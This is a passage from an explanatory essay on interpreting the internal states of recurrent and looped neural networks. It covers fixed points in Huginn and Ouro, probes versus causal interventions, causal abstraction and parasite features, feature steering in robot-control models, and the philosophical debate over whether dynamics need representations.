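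s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

After the last pass, two final layers turn the state into word probabilities. Because every pass uses the same R and e, fixed points and attractors are again well defined, unlike in models where each layer has its own weights.

Suppose the state is one number and the block computes s(i) = 0.5s(i−1) + e, where e represents the text. With e = 3, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and one that starts at 10 moves to 8, 7 and 6.5. Both approach the fixed point at 6. With e = 1, the fixed point is 2, so the final state depends on the text and not on the random start. If the model received e only as its starting state, repeated halving would bring the state toward 0 for every text. Supplying e again at every pass, which researchers call input injection, prevents this.

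Geiping and colleagues plotted the state's path for selected tokens. Many paths settled at a fixed point. Others, such as the path for the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, circled in what the researchers call orbits. A few, which they call sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that the model could use sliders to count its passes. They restarted the model from different random states and found the same kinds of path, which is evidence that the paths are stable. They did not disrupt an orbit or a slider to see whether the answer changed.

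Such paths were rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in the GSM8k test questions and found that about 0.02 percent did not settle at a fixed point in Huginn. The figure rose to 0.14 percent with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. These numbers depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye, but the behaviour stayed rare under other settings. If nearly all tokens in arithmetic problems settle, orbits cannot be the model's usual way of doing arithmetic.

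Blayney and colleagues also followed the state within each pass. If the whole block leaves a state unchanged, each layer inside it also has its own fixed point, which it outputs on every pass. In the one-number example, if one layer halves the state and the next adds 3, a state of 6 becomes 3 and then returns to 6 on every pass. An analyst would see a cycle when plotting the state after every layer, but a fixed point when plotting it only after complete passes.

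Convergence also does not show that a model has learned to reason. The researchers tested randomly initialised models and found that most designs approached a fixed point when they had input injection, much as clusters form in untrained recurrent networks. None was stable without injection. Ouro, a trained model without injection, kept drifting.

Blayney and colleagues varied stability directly by training small models in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state carries over at each pass. At ρ = 0.25, the models still predicted text consistently when they ran for more passes than in training, whereas at ρ = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse. Stability therefore matters for running a model for extra passes, but the experiment does not show what a fixed point represents.

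Tokens in the same text also settle after different numbers of passes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.14 between a token's position in Huginn's input and the number of passes it takes to settle. Other models are designed to find a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes "Attractor Models", which repeat a block until the state almost stops changing and then produce their output from that state.

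### Content that persists without storage

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two methods of turning Huginn's intermediate states into words. Their results differed systematically between layers and gave little evidence of readable reasoning steps. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a different readout, based on the average Jacobian between an earlier and a later state. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, they could decode "Tokyo" from the second or third pass to the sixteenth.

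The interventions ruled out a memory like the one in the flip-flop network, although the behavior looks like one. Wang and Reid left the state alone and replaced the injected embedding partway through with that of a prompt that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came after 12 of the 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. The one-number example behaves similarly. If e changes from 3 to 1 when the state is at 6, the next states are 4 and 3, so the state covers three quarters of the distance to the new fixed point in two passes.

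In another test, they switched the injection off from the eighth pass onward. The latent answer's median rank among all words fell from 11 to 2,749 at that pass, and then to about chance. But switching off the injection could also harm the model by creating an input it never received in training. The swap avoids this problem because both embeddings come from ordinary prompts. Although it involved only three pairs of prompts, the swap is good evidence that Huginn recomputes the answer from the text at every pass.

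The version of Ouro that Wang and Reid tested passes the text through all 48 of its layers four times, and it is trained so that the state at the end of each pass can be read directly as words. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first pass contained only words such as "footwear", and "Italy" appeared in the second. Each later pass recomputed "Italy" instead of carrying the same vector forward. To change or remove such content, Wang and Reid had to intervene in every remaining pass, because the next pass tended to rebuild it. So a single failed intervention in Ouro is weak evidence that the model does not use the content.

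## Tests that separate a readable signal from an interpretation

### Decoding and causal use

A probe can recover a variable from activations that have no effect on the output, and changing activations can alter the output even when a probe recovers little from them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both in a vision transformer they trained to count up to ten black shapes. The model divides an image into patches and carries one vector per patch through 12 layers. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses it to predict the count.

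Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a second version without B. In the middle layers, copying the vector at A from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1.

| Vector | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
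| Patch with a shape | middle | weak, but improving with depth | changes the answer |
| Patch with a shape | final | above 90 percent | none |
| CLS token | middle | above 90 percent | none |
| CLS token | final | above 90 percent | changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers, attention no longer carries the count from the patches to the CLS token. If so, the count in the patch vectors is decodable but unused, like the second tally in the first section's two-variable system.

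The evidence that a network can use information that a probe cannot read is weaker, because the probes may have scored low for lack of training data. Each vector has 768 components, and the probes had only 750 training images, with one vector of each kind per image. The copied vectors also carried the count imperfectly. When the researchers copied a rectangle's vector from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone, the model's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. They checked 20 pairs of images in a single trained model.

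### How flexible the map may be

Copying a whole vector shows that something in it matters, but not which variable. Causal abstraction tests this more specifically by comparing the network with an algorithm. An analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies only the part of the state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's would if that variable were swapped.

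Suppose a network must answer "yes" if two pairs of shapes are both matched or both unmatched, and "no" otherwise. For a circle with a circle and a star with a square, the answer is "no". If the network stores "matched" or "unmatched" for each pair, copying "unmatched" into the first pair's variable should change the answer to "yes".

Variables seldom occupy separate units, so analysts first fit an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the state in new coordinates, and then copy one or more of those coordinates. Most use a rotation or another linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes this test in any network that meets five conditions:

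- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are easy to meet. Text satisfies the first, and a transformer with random initial weights almost surely satisfies the second if its arithmetic is exact. The result holds because each state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable and return it as a coordinate. After someone copies that coordinate into another run, the inverse map can select a state that leads to the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

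Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, an algorithm that tracks the order of the names passed the test 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its scores roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

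Limiting analysts to linear maps would avoid this trivial success, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, and some do not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that memorise sequences by using a vector's direction to represent each symbol and its magnitude to represent the symbol's position. The dilemma in the title is that analysts can miss real variables if they limit the maps strictly, but will admit false ones if they set no limit.

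Hilary Putnam raised this problem in philosophy in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that any ordinary physical system implements any finite automaton. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, p₁ to p₄, and the automaton alternates between A and B. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes through the automaton's sequence A, B, A, B.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping must also hold for states and inputs that never occurred. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found this requirement still too weak, because a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, each realised by a separate part of the system, with the right causal relations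 between the parts.

The theorem about neural networks is harder to answer because the alignments it guarantees do support interventions on separate variables, as Geiger and colleagues point out. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since anyone with the map can use it to control the output. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

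The experiments support this reply. The nonlinear map generalised well to new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. A held-out test set is therefore informative only if it differs from the training set in a way that is relevant to the algorithm.

### False variables from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false variables. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). Pythia-1B does not follow this rule either, but a linear map made it appear to do so.

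Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the model produces a plural verb when n is above zero. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1, and g has no effect on the verb. An analyst rewrites the state in the coordinates g + n and g, which are −2 and −1 for a masculine subject and 0 and 1 for a feminine one. Copying the first coordinate from the feminine sentence into the masculine one gives 0 and −1. Converting back gives g = −1 and n = 1, so the model produces a plural verb. The intervention has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, but this connection comes from the analyst's choice of coordinates, not from the model.

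Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that invertible linear maps can find such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Rotations can also find one, under stricter conditions.

A more worrying example is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had considered plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a "no carry" value into a coordinate found with a linear map changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model hardly depends on these directions to add, although other parts of it may have compensated for their removal.

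Another check is to plot the states before any intervention. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the inputs lay in a neutral region between the two effects, and only the intervention moved them out. An analyst should therefore check that a variable already affects the model's output without intervention.

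### Whether the reading has dynamics of its own

These tests look at a state at one moment, whereas an interpretation of a trajectory should also account for how the variable changes. Let φ be a reading, a function that assigns a value to each state x, and let F be the network's update. The reading is closed if some function f satisfies

φ(F(x, u)) = f(φ(x), u)

for every state x and input u. The current reading and the input are then enough to determine the next reading.

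Consider a system that adds up its inputs, x′ = x + u. The table gives four readings of its state.

| Reading | Next reading | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| x itself | add u | yes |
| Sign of x | depends on the size of x | no |
| Remainder when x is divided by 3 (whole numbers only) | add u and take the remainder | yes |
| The number 7, whatever x is | 7 | yes |

The sign fails because 0.1 and 2 are both positive, but an input of −1 changes them to −0.9 and 1. If the system outputs the sign of x, the positive numbers form a decision region, but knowing that the state is in this region is not enough to predict the output after the next input. Any two different values a and b have opposite signs after the input −(a + b)/2, so no two states are predictively equivalent, and any reading coarser than x itself also fails. The sentiment classifiers resemble this system, since knowing that a review is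 "positive so far" does not determine whether one harsh sentence will change the classification.

A decision region can be a state variable if the dynamics erase the differences inside it. In the flip-flop network, the state returns to one of eight stable points after each pulse. If the pulses are strong and far enough apart, the stored signs and the next pulse determine the new signs. If pulses arrive before the state has settled, the same reading may fail. An analyst therefore has to specify the states and inputs for which a reading is supposed to be closed. Blair and Pollack's splitting method for extracting automata applies the same test.

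A reading can pass the closure test without being informative, as a constant does. It can also pass when the system makes no causal use of it. The unused tally in the two-variable system passes because each new value is half the old one plus the input. In a trained network, closure will hold only approximately, and small errors at each step can add up, as they did when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran their linearised sentiment network over whole reviews.

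Closure also doesn't determine what a reading is about. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, study readings whose values are beliefs about a hidden variable. They call φ an interpretation map and require f to update beliefs by Bayes's rule under a stated model of the world. For a deterministic machine, updating the state and then reading off the belief must give the same result as reading off the belief and then updating it, for any input the model allows.

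One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. This is x′ = x + u with inputs of 1 and −1. Suppose 1 means heads and −1 means tails, and the coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. If both are equally likely when x = 0, the probability of the first coin is

φ(x) = 4ˣ / (1 + 4ˣ)

Suppose a machine's state x starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time a coin lands heads. If the coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and both are equally likely at first, x can be interpreted as a probability of 4^x/(1 + 4^x) that the coin favours heads. This is 0.80 at x = 1 and 0.94 at x = 2, as Bayes's rule requires after one and two heads. But if the two candidate probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, replacing 4 with 1.5 works equally well, and the same states mean 0.60 and 0.69. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either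 interpretation.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. The condition involves only the machine's internal dynamics, so the beliefs attributed to the machine can be consistent and still wrong about its surroundings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise leaves the choice of interpretation map to the observer. Kolen's observers' paradox had already illustrated this freedom for automata.

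A machine's dynamics still limit how it can be interpreted. A finite-state machine that can move from any state to any other under every input has only trivial interpretations, in which every state is assigned the same belief. Virgo and colleagues also allow that facts outside the dynamics, such as a designer's intention, might favour one interpretation. For a trained network, the training data can do this, as they did in the experiments on belief states.

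### Features in robot-control models

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from control theory to models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. A feature is any measurable property of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts an object. The paper calls a feature observable at a layer if a single map recovers its value from that layer's activations for every input. This is decodability, which differs from observability in Kalman's sense. A feature is controllable if applying a single map to the activations always produces a trajectory in which the feature falls within a target range.

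Linear probes recovered the position of the robot's hand well, with R² between 0.81 and 1.00 (where 1 is perfect). This is unsurprising, because most of the models receive measurements of the robot's own position as input. The probes recovered the robot's movement commands less well. To control a feature, the researchers made the smallest change to the activations that brought the probe's prediction into the target range. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice.

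| Preferred choice | No change | Better prompt | Earlier steering method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects on behaviour, most of them on a physical robot.

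Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues objected in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (August 2026) that this notion of controllability only checks whether a change propagates through the activations and does not require a change in behaviour. The objection does not apply to the current wording, which requires the robot's trajectory to reach the target, but it may apply to an earlier wording.

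An intervention that always produces the desired movement may still work through a direction that the model does not normally use for that feature, as the parasite features did. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, steerability. If an intervention shifts the encoded height of a mug, for example, the robot should act as it would if the mug were at that height.

One paper distinguishes weak decodability, in which a probe works on familiar data, from strong decodability, in which the same probe also responds correctly when someone changes the inputs that the feature depends on. The paper's example is task progress, the fraction of time remaining in a task. A probe on an early layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95, but replacing the fruit named in the instruction with another hardly changed the probe's reading, apparently because it was following the images alone.

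A second probe, trained on such swaps with the label "no progress", did respond, although its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. This is weaker than strong decodability by the researchers' own definition, because they retrained the probe on the change they were testing. It does show that the activations differ between matching and mismatched instructions. The robot made no visible use of this difference, since it still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials with a swapped instruction.

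Shifting the progress signal forward by 0.2 did not steer the robot either. Probe readings on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not match those from later in the demonstration. This result covers only one direction, one layer and one size of change. Steering is also a hard standard to apply to progress, because changing only this signal leaves the camera images and the arm's position as they were, so an action suited to a later moment might make no sense.

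A signal that reliably accompanies failure is still useful for monitoring, even if the model doesn't use it. A detector that raises an alarm when predicted progress stalls separated normal runs from disturbed ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It beat two detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance.

### Dynamics without representation

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that a trajectory needs an interpretation at all. Tim van Gelder made the best-known case in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. As it speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine again. The angle θ of the arms obeys

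d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, n a gearing constant, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r friction.

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, because the two match only when the speed is steady. While the arms are moving, one angle can go with many speeds. The angle and the speed also influence each other continuously, a relation he considered too subtle for the word "represents" to capture. In his view, the equation already explains how the governor works, and calling the angle a representation adds nothing.

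Randall Beer applied a similar approach to a neural network in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). A simulated agent moved from side to side beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer treated the network, the body and the object as one dynamical system and explained the agent's choice by how the system's trajectories diverge as the agent scans the object. His explanation did not need an internal state that means "circle". Sussillo and Barak's account of the flip-flop network is partly similar, since we can use the saddles to predict which pulses will switch the state without knowing what the pulses stand for.

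William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), arguing that the angle of the governor's arms does stand in for the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it to regulate the steam. These are two of the three criteria for representation that Geiger and colleagues adopt. The third is that misrepresentation must be possible. The governor arguably meets this one too, because if the arms jam in a low position, the valve stays open as though the engine were running slowly.

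The third criterion also shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Geiger and colleagues note that an analyst can usually replace an algorithm that a network follows imperfectly with a more complicated one that also fits the network's mistakes, so that they no longer count as mistakes. Likewise, nothing in the equations for a jammed governor identifies its state as wrong. Calling a state wrong means preferring a simpler account that fits less exactly, which is reasonable if that account predicts new cases better.

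Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had raised a different difficulty in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). Explanations without representation are much less convincing for tasks that depend on absent or abstract things. The engine's speed acts on the governor at every moment, so the governor never has to keep track of anything absent. The flip-flop network, however, has to preserve the sign of a pulse that has ended, and no current input can supply that sign.

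The looped language model Huginn partly resembles both systems. Its decoded answer follows the text it receives again at every pass, much as the governor's arms follow the engine. But the prompt about the country famous for sushi does not contain the word "Tokyo", so the model has to produce something its current input does not directly supply.
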